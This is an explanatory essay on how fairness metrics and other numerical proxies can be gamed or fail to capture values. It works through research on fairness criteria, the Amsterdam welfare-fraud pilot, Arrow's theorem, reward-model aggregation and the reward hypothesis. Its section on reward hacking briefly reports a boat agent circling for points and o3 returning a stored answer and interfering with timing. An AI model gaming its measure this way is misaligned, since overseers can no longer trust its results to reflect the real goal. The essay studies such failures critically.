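An organisation can often meet a numerical criterion of fairness without achieving its purpose, so meeting one does not guarantee any real fairness. This makes conflict between the criteria more serious. Applicants game decision systems too, but here the organisation that makes the decisions can also game the criterion.

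In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who meets demographic parity by choosing unqualified members of a minority group. When those chosen do badly, the employer can cite their record to justify discriminating against the group later. The paper mentions a milder version that apparently occurs in practice, in which auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but nobody checks that it invites the best ones.

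Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 30 of them qualified. A firm hires 20 qualified people from the majority group and 20 people at random from the minority group, about six of whom will be qualified. Demographic parity holds because the firm hires the same share of each group. But it has rejected a third of the qualified majority applicants and about 80 per cent of the qualified minority applicants, so a check for equal miss rates would expose the practice. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that a decision-maker can game several criteria in this way, demographic parity most easily.

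The employer need not be malicious. In another of Dwork's examples, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the other group. A firm that recruits from finance can hire equal shares of both groups and still get the less talented students from one of them.

### Levelling down

A criterion that requires two groups to be equal does not specify the level at which they should be equal. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often reach equality by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down.

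One example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 60 of 100 future cancers among Black patients and 80 of 100 among white patients. The developers classify more borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the number caught in that group to 70, and then stop because any further gain would cause too many false alarms. They can close the remaining gap by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk until the system misses ten more of their cancers, but this last step equalises the miss rates without helping any patients.

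A developer who wants the most accurate system that satisfies the fairness criterion will tend to close the gap between groups partly by worsening results for the better-off group. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the system is least confident, and both groups contain such cases. Closing the whole gap by improving results for the worse-off group would mean changing decisions about which the system is more confident. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a calibrated classifier, the optimal strategy is to move both groups towards each other.

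They also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets. Fairlearn raised the chosen rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged one under all three criteria they tried. IBM's toolkit did the same in the example they show. They report a worse pattern in computer vision, where another team found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate for every group.

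The toolkit experiments show that the better-off group lost something, but they do not always show that nobody else gained. A bank with money for a fixed number of loans can lend to more women only by lending to fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that bring no gain to anyone else, and medical screening is a better example of these than lending.

Developers may not notice the loss, because they commonly report only the difference between groups. That difference is zero whether the system catches 80 or 40 per cent of cancers in each group. The level of care then goes unmentioned, like beauty in Neth's example, and optimisation can sacrifice it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality.

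### Fair to each group but not to subgroups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If there are equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race. It therefore satisfies demographic parity by race and by gender, even though it rejects every Black woman.

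One remedy is to check combinations of characteristics as well, but their number grows quickly. With 18 yes-or-no characteristics there are 262,144 combinations, most of which will contain few people or none. Kearns and colleagues prove that detecting whether a classifier is unfair to some group in a large, structured collection is as hard as a standard machine learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case. Common learning methods often handle that problem well in practice, so they use such methods in a game between a "Learner", which looks for an accurate classifier, and an "Auditor", which looks for the subgroup it treats worst. On a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected characteristics, the method found classifiers that were approximately fair to a large class of subgroups and still made useful predictions.

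No classifier that makes mistakes can be fair to every possible subgroup, since it is always unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Someone must decide which subgroups a fairness criterion should cover, because the mathematics does not determine this.

The problem also arises unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2019 finding that common methods of removing bias often meet a fairness criterion for each characteristic separately, but leave substantial unfairness to groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

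### Choosing the test

An organisation can also keep testing a system until it passes a fairness test. In their 2024 paper *Fairness Hacking*, Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff distinguish two ways to do this. A developer can keep the same criterion and change which characteristics the analysis includes, or keep the characteristics and try other criteria until the system looks fair. Since the criteria conflict, a system that fails one may well pass another.

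A company can also meet a fairness criterion without making its models fairer by testing many of them, because tests on limited samples are noisy. Suppose it considers a model fair if the measured acceptance rates of two groups are within 2 percentage points. Its models have true acceptance rates of 40 per cent for one group and 30 per cent for the other, and it tests each model on 100 people per group. A single model has about a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 equally unfair models on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 88 per cent. This is another case of best-of-n sampling, with measured fairness as the score. Retesting the selected model on new people would probably reveal the gap.

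Weak testing makes such luck more likely to go unnoticed. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an analysis of published fairness methods in computer vision, which found that error rates had not been measured on data held back from training for any of the methods. They add that a developer who searches through many designs in good faith and keeps the most accurate one that meets a limit on disparity will probably end up levelling down.

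### When the recorded outcome is itself a proxy

Equal predictive value and equal error rates compare a system's predictions with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor measure of what matters, a system can satisfy either criterion and still be unfair. The COMPAS data, for example, record who came to the attention of the police rather than who committed a crime.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's treatment, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But people with worse access to care cost less at the same level of illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit based on cost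 would have revealed little wrong. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the algorithm predicted. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the algorithm predicted a combination of health and cost, this excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

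This improvement came from a better proxy for need and didn't require a fairness constraint. The new proxy is still imperfect. It counts only illnesses that doctors have diagnosed and recorded, so it may continue to understate illness among people who see doctors less often.

### Harm that arrives later

The criteria so far describe a single round of decisions, but decisions also change people's circumstances. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu and colleagues, 2018) models this with a bank that lends to people in two groups according to their credit scores. Borrowers who repay gain points and those who default lose points, so lending to people who cannot repay leaves them worse off.

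In the simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to people whose chance of repayment is above 80 per cent. Without a fairness criterion, such a bank makes no loans that it expects to lower the borrower's score.

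A constraint can change this. Suppose a disadvantaged group of 100 people includes ten with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 40 with a 50 per cent chance. Lending only to the ten raises the group's average score by about 5 points. If demographic parity leads the bank to lend to all 50, lending rates become equal across groups, but the disadvantaged group's average score falls by about 10 points.

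Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and a requirement to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group can lower a group's average score in this way. Either constraint can also raise it. As the bank lends to more of the group, the average score first rises and then falls, and an unconstrained bank may stop before the peak. In the example, borrowers with a 75 per cent chance of repaying would benefit from loans that the bank would refuse. A constraint's effect therefore depends on how much it increases lending, much as a reward model's effect depends on optimisation pressure. The model covers only one round of lending and measures people's welfare by their credit scores alone.

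### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2019 Amsterdam tried to build a fair system, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. An investigation can involve demands for bank statements and unannounced home visits, and by the city's own figures more than half find nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project in a joint investigation. The city gave the journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data.

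The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers' past judgements, including any prejudice in them, therefore became the standard for what deserved investigation.

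Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version on four criteria.

| Percentage | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Of flagged applicants, wrongly flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| Of all applicants, wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Of applicants who did not merit investigation, wrongly flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |

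Three of the four criteria make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants. The one in the second row makes it look biased against Dutch applicants, because they were more likely to have been flagged by mistake if they were flagged.

The city chose the third criterion, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly, and it thought the second criterion was too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants in this data merited investigation. If the model met the city's criterion by wrongly flagging 13.7 per cent of each group, an applicant with nothing to investigate would still be more likely to be flagged if non-Dutch (34 per cent) than if Dutch (26 per cent).

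To remove the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave less weight to those from applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those from applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not merit investigation. In tests, the gap on the city's chosen criterion almost disappeared, but the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. The difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew substantially.

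The theorems show that a system cannot meet every fairness criterion at once when base rates differ, but a bad system can still improve on all of them together. This is a weaker result than the mathematically guaranteed trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes.

Before the pilot, the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In 2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

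The reason for the reversal is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, since over half the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. It doubts that this explains the reversal, but the city's choice of criterion could account for part of it. If a model flagged everyone, it would wrongly flag every applicant who did not merit investigation. In the earlier data, that would be 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch ones. If the pilot's applicants were similar, flagging too many people would in itself push the measure towards showing bias against Dutch applicants.

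Chance may also have contributed to the gap. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of the men, a gap of 22 per cent or more would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of the men, such a gap would appear about one time in thirty.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. Some of the team had wanted another year to refine it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

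Even a model that met the city's criterion perfectly would not have resolved two objections to the project. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had called for the project to end in March 2022, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the system was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, which is the subgroup problem that Kearns and colleagues describe.

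### Fairness metrics as a way to detect discrimination

Organisations should keep measuring disparities. Amsterdam found the bias in its first model by testing for it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare algorithm flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

The same measurements showed that Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. When the city abandoned Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias. Comparing an algorithm with the existing process is therefore more informative than demanding that every gap be zero.

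Although Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise equality measures, they consider them a helpful warning when people use them only for diagnosis. They say the harm comes from using the measures to choose which model to deploy, and call this another example of Goodhart's law. The statistician Andrew Gelman takes a similar view of the Amsterdam case in a blog post, *The Limits of Ethical AI*. He sees nothing wrong with estimating disparities but advises against calling the results "fairness", and blames a false intuition that every disparity could be zero at once. He would rather put a value on each good and bad outcome, maximise the total and compensate people the system misclassifies.

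That proposal still needs someone to decide how bad a wrongful home visit is compared with a missed fraud. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) concludes that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone and that the choice is political. A sum also hides who bears the harms, which fairness metrics show.

A metric is hard to keep purely diagnostic once a law or contract depends on it. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening staff with AI unless they carry out a bias audit. An employer who needs a good audit result has a reason to choose the criterion, groups and model to get it. Auditors can make this harder by choosing the criteria themselves, publishing each group's rates as well as the differences between them, and checking outcomes the system was not trained to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

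## Whether an ideal criterion for values exists

Amsterdam's officials had to choose between fairness criteria because no system could meet them all. A more general worry is that no ideal criterion for human values exists, so any number that a system optimises must misrepresent those values in some cases. The claim that no ideal criterion exists can mean that nobody can write a complete one down, that no rule for combining different people's values meets every reasonable condition, or that even one person's values do not fit on a single scale.

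Any of these claims could be true without the others. A person could have a definite ranking of all possible outcomes that is too long to write out. Three people could each write down a short, complete ranking and still have no acceptable way to combine the three.

### Writing the criterion down

Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that a doctor cannot treat a patient by maximising a single health score. Blood pressure usually matters more than triglycerides, and for a diabetic insulin may matter more than either, but the order can change if the risk of a stroke is high. Nobody could amend one score to cover every such case. They compare this with the law, where judges have to settle what the statutes could not specify.

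There are limits to what people can write down, but a complete criterion for values might still exist. In a trivial sense, one does. Kloumann and Tygert describe a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Whatever happens maximises this function, so it doesn't help anyone choose what to do.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. Researchers have tried to use moral dilemmas as benchmarks. In one, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge. A theory that counts only consequences recommends acting in both cases, while a Kantian theory forbids at least the push. A benchmark that marks one answer as correct therefore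 assumes a disputed theory. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask whose values a system follows. Because the theories disagree, a test score cannot establish which answer is right, though the disagreement does not prove that there is no right answer.

### Combining people's rankings

Suppose three residents are choosing what their town should build.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Clinic |
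| Ben | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Cara | Clinic | Park | Library |

Ana and Cara prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Cara prefer the clinic to the park. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. No score can represent these majority preferences, because the park would need a higher score than the library, the library a higher score than the clinic, and the clinic a higher score than the park.

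If the town first votes between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Suppose at least two people rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into a group ranking. Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

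- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, and the group ranking is always complete and free of cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group ranking follows whatever the others want.

Majority voting violates the condition that rules out cycles. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, avoids cycles but lets a third option affect the ranking of the other two.

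### What a reward model does when raters disagree

Reward models use something close to a Borda count, although their designers may not have chosen it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies "hidden context", anything that influences a rater's choice but does not appear in the data, such as who the rater is. It proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to such data ranks answers by their Borda count. Optimising for reward therefore means looking for the answer with the highest Borda count.

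Suppose ten raters rank three answers from a chatbot, one blunt, one gentle and one evasive. Six rank them blunt, gentle, evasive, and four rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. If each first place earns two points, each second place one and each third place none, the blunt answer gets 12 points, the gentle one 14 and the evasive one 4. The gentle answer wins, although six of the ten raters prefer the blunt one.

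The reward model reaches the same result if the raters compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates against the others have the same total as its actual win rates. That total is 1.2 for the blunt answer (0.6 + 0.6) and 1.4 for the gentle one (0.4 + 1.0), so the gentle answer gets the higher score, by about 0.3 points. The model therefore predicts that raters will choose the gentle answer over the blunt one 58 per cent of the time, but they do so only 40 per cent of the time.

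If the developers had left out the evasive answer, the blunt one would have won by six votes to four. The choice of answers for comparison can therefore change which answer the policy learns to give, even if no rater changes their mind. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because the model has already fitted the data as well as it can.

The gentle answer could still be a reasonable choice, since no rater ranks it last and many people would call it a sensible compromise. But this compromise is a result of the fitting procedure, and nobody decided that the procedure should produce it.

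### Asking how much people care

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Suppose the residents instead score each option out of 10. Ana gives the park 10, the library 9 and the clinic 0. Ben gives the library 10, the clinic 3 and the park 0. Cara gives the clinic 10, the park 6 and the library 5. The library wins with 24 points, ahead of the park with 16 and the clinic with 13. Adding scores never produces a cycle, and a third option cannot affect the order of the other two if people's scores stay the same.

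This assumes that a point means the same to each resident. If Cara is seriously ill and has ten times as much at stake, multiplying her scores by ten gives the clinic 103 points, the park 70 and the library 69. The scores do not determine the right multiplier, so someone has to judge how one person's gains compare with another's. Residents who know how the town will use the scores also have a reason to exaggerate.

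Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that the strength of preferences can't be compared between people and that voters need a reason to be honest. He is right about comparability, since a system that observed people closely might estimate how much they care. However, the usual training data for reward models record only which answer a rater preferred, not by how much. His point about honesty is mistaken, because Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone votes honestly.

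### Impossibility results from population ethics

Eckersley's main argument is about cases where even a perfect measure of everyone's welfare would not be enough. It comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved, for several sets of plausible conditions on such comparisons, that the conditions in each set cannot all hold. Eckersley presents a simple set of four conditions, which these invented figures illustrate.

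| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| Small | 1 million at 100 |
| Mixed | 1 million at 101 and 100 million at 1 |
| Equal | 101 million at 2 |
| Improved | 101 million at 3 |

According to Dominance Addition, a population does not get worse if its members become better off and new people with lives worth living join them. Mixed is therefore at least as good as Small.

Inequality Aversion holds that if the worse-off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a level slightly above that of the worse-off. If 100 million people are enough, Equal is at least as good as Mixed. (Its total and average welfare are also slightly higher.)

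Under Egalitarian Dominance, a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second. Improved is therefore better than Equal.

The Quality Condition holds that some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living. If Small is that high-welfare population and a welfare of 3 counts as barely worth living, then Small is at least as good as Improved.

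Together, the four conditions imply that Small is better than itself. Any utility function must therefore break at least one of them. Maximising total welfare breaks the Quality Condition, because Improved has a total of 303 million and Small only 100 million. Maximising average welfare breaks Dominance Addition, because the average drops from 100 in Small to about 2 in Mixed.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a fixed utility function. Some philosophers would give up one of the conditions, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree about which to give up. Learning the function from human feedback does not avoid the problem, because the people giving feedback have the same conflicting intuitions.

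He proposes that a system could leave some comparisons undecided. It must leave at least two of the four undecided, because any three determine the fourth. Alternatively, it could assign probabilities to different orderings. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken.

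The system still has to act, and if it averages the candidate utility functions and maximises the result, it has a single utility function again and the theorem applies to it. Eckersley suggests, among other things, that the system take the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. He also conjectures that powerful agents with open-ended objectives, and no uncertainty about them, will almost always try to disempower others.

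The theorem matters most for decisions that affect who will exist. Eckersley thinks similar tensions already arise in smaller decisions, such as how a hospital divides its doctors' time. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it, because it relies on comparing populations of different sizes.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one fully informed person can face options that no single number ranks correctly. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) illustrates her "small improvement argument" with a choice between desserts. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, so if the two desserts had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier, in which case the plain pie is neither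 better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

A utility function cannot represent the preferences of someone who prefers pie with cream to plain pie, has no preference between plain pie and sorbet, and does not prefer pie with cream to sorbet. Having no preference between plain pie and sorbet would require u(pie) = u(sorbet). Since u(pie with cream) is greater than u(pie), it would also be greater than u(sorbet), so the person would have to prefer pie with cream to sorbet.

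Chang calls such options "on a par", and calls choices between them hard choices. Whether a choice is hard is separate from whether it is important. Chang doesn't think hard choices come from ignorance, since the person has tasted both desserts and is the authority on how they taste. A choice between incommensurable values can also be easy. No unit measures both watching television and falling in love, but most people could easily say which they would rather do. A system could represent that ranking with numbers, so the argument against a single scale requires that some options be on a par, as well as that they lack a common unit.

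A sceptic could reply that people judge similar things more precisely than different ones. The person might easily tell that cream improves a pie, but have only a rough idea of how the pie compares with the sorbet. The dessert example therefore does not rule out a hidden ranking, because the improvement might be too small to notice when comparing the pie with the sorbet. Even if such a ranking exists, a designer could not reliably recover it from what the person says.

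Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Chang holds that a person facing a hard choice can create a new reason for choosing an option by committing to it, and Goodman thinks only a person can do this. The mathematical part of the argument, however, counts only against systems that reduce every option to one number. A system that left some comparisons open, as Eckersley proposes, could identify a hard choice and hand it to a person.

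### The case against a single scalar objective

Kloumann and Tygert object to relying on any scalar objective, meaning a single number to maximise. One of their arguments is that a Condorcet cycle can occur within one person's preferences. Someone comparing universities on several criteria may find that Princeton beats Stanford on most of the criteria, Stanford beats Yale on most, and Yale beats Princeton on most. The cycle depends on deciding by a majority of criteria. Adding up weighted scores for each university would avoid it, but the person would then have to choose the weights.

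Another of their arguments comes from statistics. Suppose researchers take one measurement each of a child's height, the brightness of a star and the price of tea, all with independent random errors of the same size in suitable units. Charles Stein and Willard James proved that they can reduce the expected total squared error by letting each estimate depend on the other two measurements. If the measurements are 1, 2 and 2, for example, the basic James–Stein formula lowers each estimate by a ninth. This makes sense only if nothing but the total error matters. The estimate of the child's height may become less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who needs only the height.

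Some critics accept that a single objective may be enough for a simple task, such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner, but they claim it cannot be enough for sophisticated algorithms that have to deal with people.

Measuring people's values can also lead to value capture, in which people come to care about the score instead of what it was meant to measure. As Neth explains, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen objects that this distorts their values. For example, someone who starts counting steps to improve their health may end up caring about the count itself and walk on an injured foot to reach the daily target.

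Neth also argues that value capture is often bad because maximising the metric can leave people worse off by the values they had before. Value capture can also hide the problem. If a person now cares only about steps, the number of steps will perfectly measure the preferences that a system learns from that person. The gap between proxy and true objective has closed only because the person's values have moved towards the proxy.

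### When preferences fit on one scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for a single scale in 1944. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences between gambles, and has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.
- Continuity: if a is better than b and b is better than c, some gamble between a and c is exactly as good as b.
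- Independence: a person who prefers a to b still does so after the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The best outcome can be assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between getting an apple pie for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the pie has a utility of 0.7. The person's choices therefore provide a common scale even for things that have no natural unit.

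This answers the objection that different values lack a common unit, but the other objections are to the axioms. Parity conflicts with completeness, and the cycle of universities conflicts with transitivity. Kloumann and Tygert use a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais to argue against independence. In the first choice, people can take $1 billion for certain or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11 per cent chance of $1 billion or a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion. Kloumann and Tygert say almost everyone takes the certain billion in the first choice and the chance of $2 billion in the second.

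Let v₁ and v₂ be the values of $1 billion and $2 billion, and let nothing have a value of 0. The two choices then imply

0.11 × v₁ > 0.10 × v₂

0.11 × v₁ < 0.10 × v₂

which cannot both be true, so no utility function fits.

Defenders of the axioms can reply that such preferences are mistakes, which a good objective should correct. This is persuasive for cyclic preferences, because a person who has them might pay a little to swap a place at Yale for one at Stanford, then Stanford for Princeton, then Princeton for Yale, and end up where they started with less money. The reply is less persuasive for parity, because someone who declines to rank a pie and a sorbet has made no obvious mistake.

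Neth thinks the axioms give very little guidance. They require coherence, but a coherent AI system could still kill everyone. The system could try to learn people's preferences, but under suitable assumptions this is equivalent to learning their utility function, so it is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this claim, the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. This is trivially true if the goal is taken to be a particular behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can then give a reward of +1 for each correct action and −1 for any other. But this requires the designer to already know the correct action in every situation.

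The reward hypothesis is more substantive if goals are understood as preferences between outcomes. Under four assumptions about what the hypothesis means, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that it holds for rewards that depend only on the current situation if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these are the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

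The extra axiom is needed to represent preferences as a sum of rewards received over time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that preferences can satisfy the original four axioms without fitting such a sum. For example, an early choice might double the value of every later gain. A simple sum cannot represent this unless the agent's current situation includes a record of the choice. To represent such preferences, the paper adds a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

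"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" establishes exactly which goals a reward can represent, but not whether human values are among them. "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" argues that accepting the hypothesis limits designers to encoding goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable options. A designer can still write a reward function for people who face hard choices, but it will settle comparisons that those people leave open.

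### Fair principles instead of true ones

Some philosophers of AI think designers should look for fair principles instead of true ones. They draw on John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on those who disagreed.

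People who disagree about morality may still agree on principles for a particular purpose. For example, they might support basic human rights for different religious or philosophical reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Another way to choose principles for AI is to ask which ones people would pick behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. People could also vote on the principles.

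Arrow's theorem still applies here, because three people's rankings of principles can form the same cycle as Ana, Ben and Cara's. But the residents could agree to draw lots, and each could accept the result as fair without thinking the town had built the best thing. A fair procedure can therefore settle what a system should do even if no ideal criterion exists. However, people who agree on a broad principle may still disagree about what it requires. Most people want AI to be fair, for example, but somebody still has to choose a criterion for fairness.

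### Neth's dilemma

Neth's argument against proxies does not depend on these disputes, because he allows that a correct way to trade off values may exist. He argues that nobody can write down a utility function that covers the many things that matter, or measure everything it requires. The functions people can use cover only a few measurable things, such as money, and maximising one of them eventually does harm if his balance conditions hold. He applies this argument to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, because both rely on proxy metrics.

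The dilemma is less severe if people stop using a narrow function once it begins to do harm, but they may not notice harm to something they do not measure.

Neth's argument also works if Chang is right, because its conditions do not require people to rank every pair of outcomes. For example, someone who cannot compare a park with a library can still see that a town with neither is worse than a town with one of them.

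### Whether a missing criterion explains reward hacking

Reward hacking can occur even when an ideal criterion exists and everyone knows what it is. In CoastRunners, OpenAI could have written the criterion in one line, as finishing ahead of the other boats, but it rewarded points instead, and the boat went round in circles. Similarly, nobody disputed what a fast program was when o3 returned a stored answer and interfered with the timing.

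People can also recognise reward hacking without a complete criterion. Ana, Ben and Cara disagree about what to build, but they would all object if a contractor put a sign saying "clinic" on an empty shed. To call something reward hacking, people only need to agree that the result defeats the purpose.

A numerical proxy need not be harmful just because people leave some options unranked. Suppose a person prefers apple pie with cream to plain apple pie, but does not rank sorbet against either. A system that scores the plain pie 5, the sorbet 5.5 and the pie with cream 6 places the sorbet arbitrarily, but it never reverses a judgement that the person has made. Raising the score can therefore never lead to a dessert that the person considers worse. Such a score exists for any finite set of options if the person's judgements contain no cycle.

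Cycles are more serious because every score must contradict at least one of the judgements. A town that ranks the library above the park goes against Ana and Cara, and optimising that ranking could replace a park with a library that the majority likes less. This favours one side in a real disagreement, but it is still not reward hacking, since nobody has exploited a flaw in a measurement.

Disagreement among raters can make reward hacking harder to detect. If raters give a flattering answer mixed reviews, developers cannot easily tell whether the policy has exploited a flaw in the reward model or produced an answer that some people really want.

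An ideal criterion would not end reward hacking, because a system would still need some way to measure whether it had met the criterion. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) compares AI systems to employees or contractors whose employer cannot see everything they do. He argues that this lack of information can lead to results the employer does not want, even if the objective represents the employer's goals perfectly.

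Suppose the residents agree that the library's value is the number of people who enjoy reading there, and that this captures everything they care about. They still need to count those people, so they install a counter on the door and pay the librarian by its total. The librarian can raise the total by choosing better books, but also by repeatedly walking through the door, which adds no readers.

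## Ways to limit the damage from an imperfect objective

If a librarian who is paid per visit inflates the count by repeatedly walking through the door, the residents could stop paying for visits above a reasonable total, protect things the counter doesn't measure, count loans as well as visitors, or change the measure once they notice the trick. Researchers have proposed versions of all these remedies for AI systems. Each requires some knowledge of how the proxy differs from the true objective.

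### Stopping early

The true objective often rises before it falls, so a developer can try to stop at the right moment. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric picture, in which the proxy and the true objective are directions. Let θ be the largest angle that might separate the two. The optimiser stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the gain from heading straight in the proxy's direction

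The walker wants to go north but has instructions to go north-east. The angle between the two directions is 45 degrees, and sin 45° is about 0.71. On open ground, each kilometre walked brings a full kilometre of progress north-east. Along the fence, it brings only 0.38 kilometres, which is below 0.71, so the walker stops there and keeps the 7 kilometres already gained to the north.

The rule uses only the size of the angle, so it has to allow for every objective within 45 degrees of north-east. A walker who really wanted to go east would get another 4.6 kilometres in that direction by following the fence instead of stopping.

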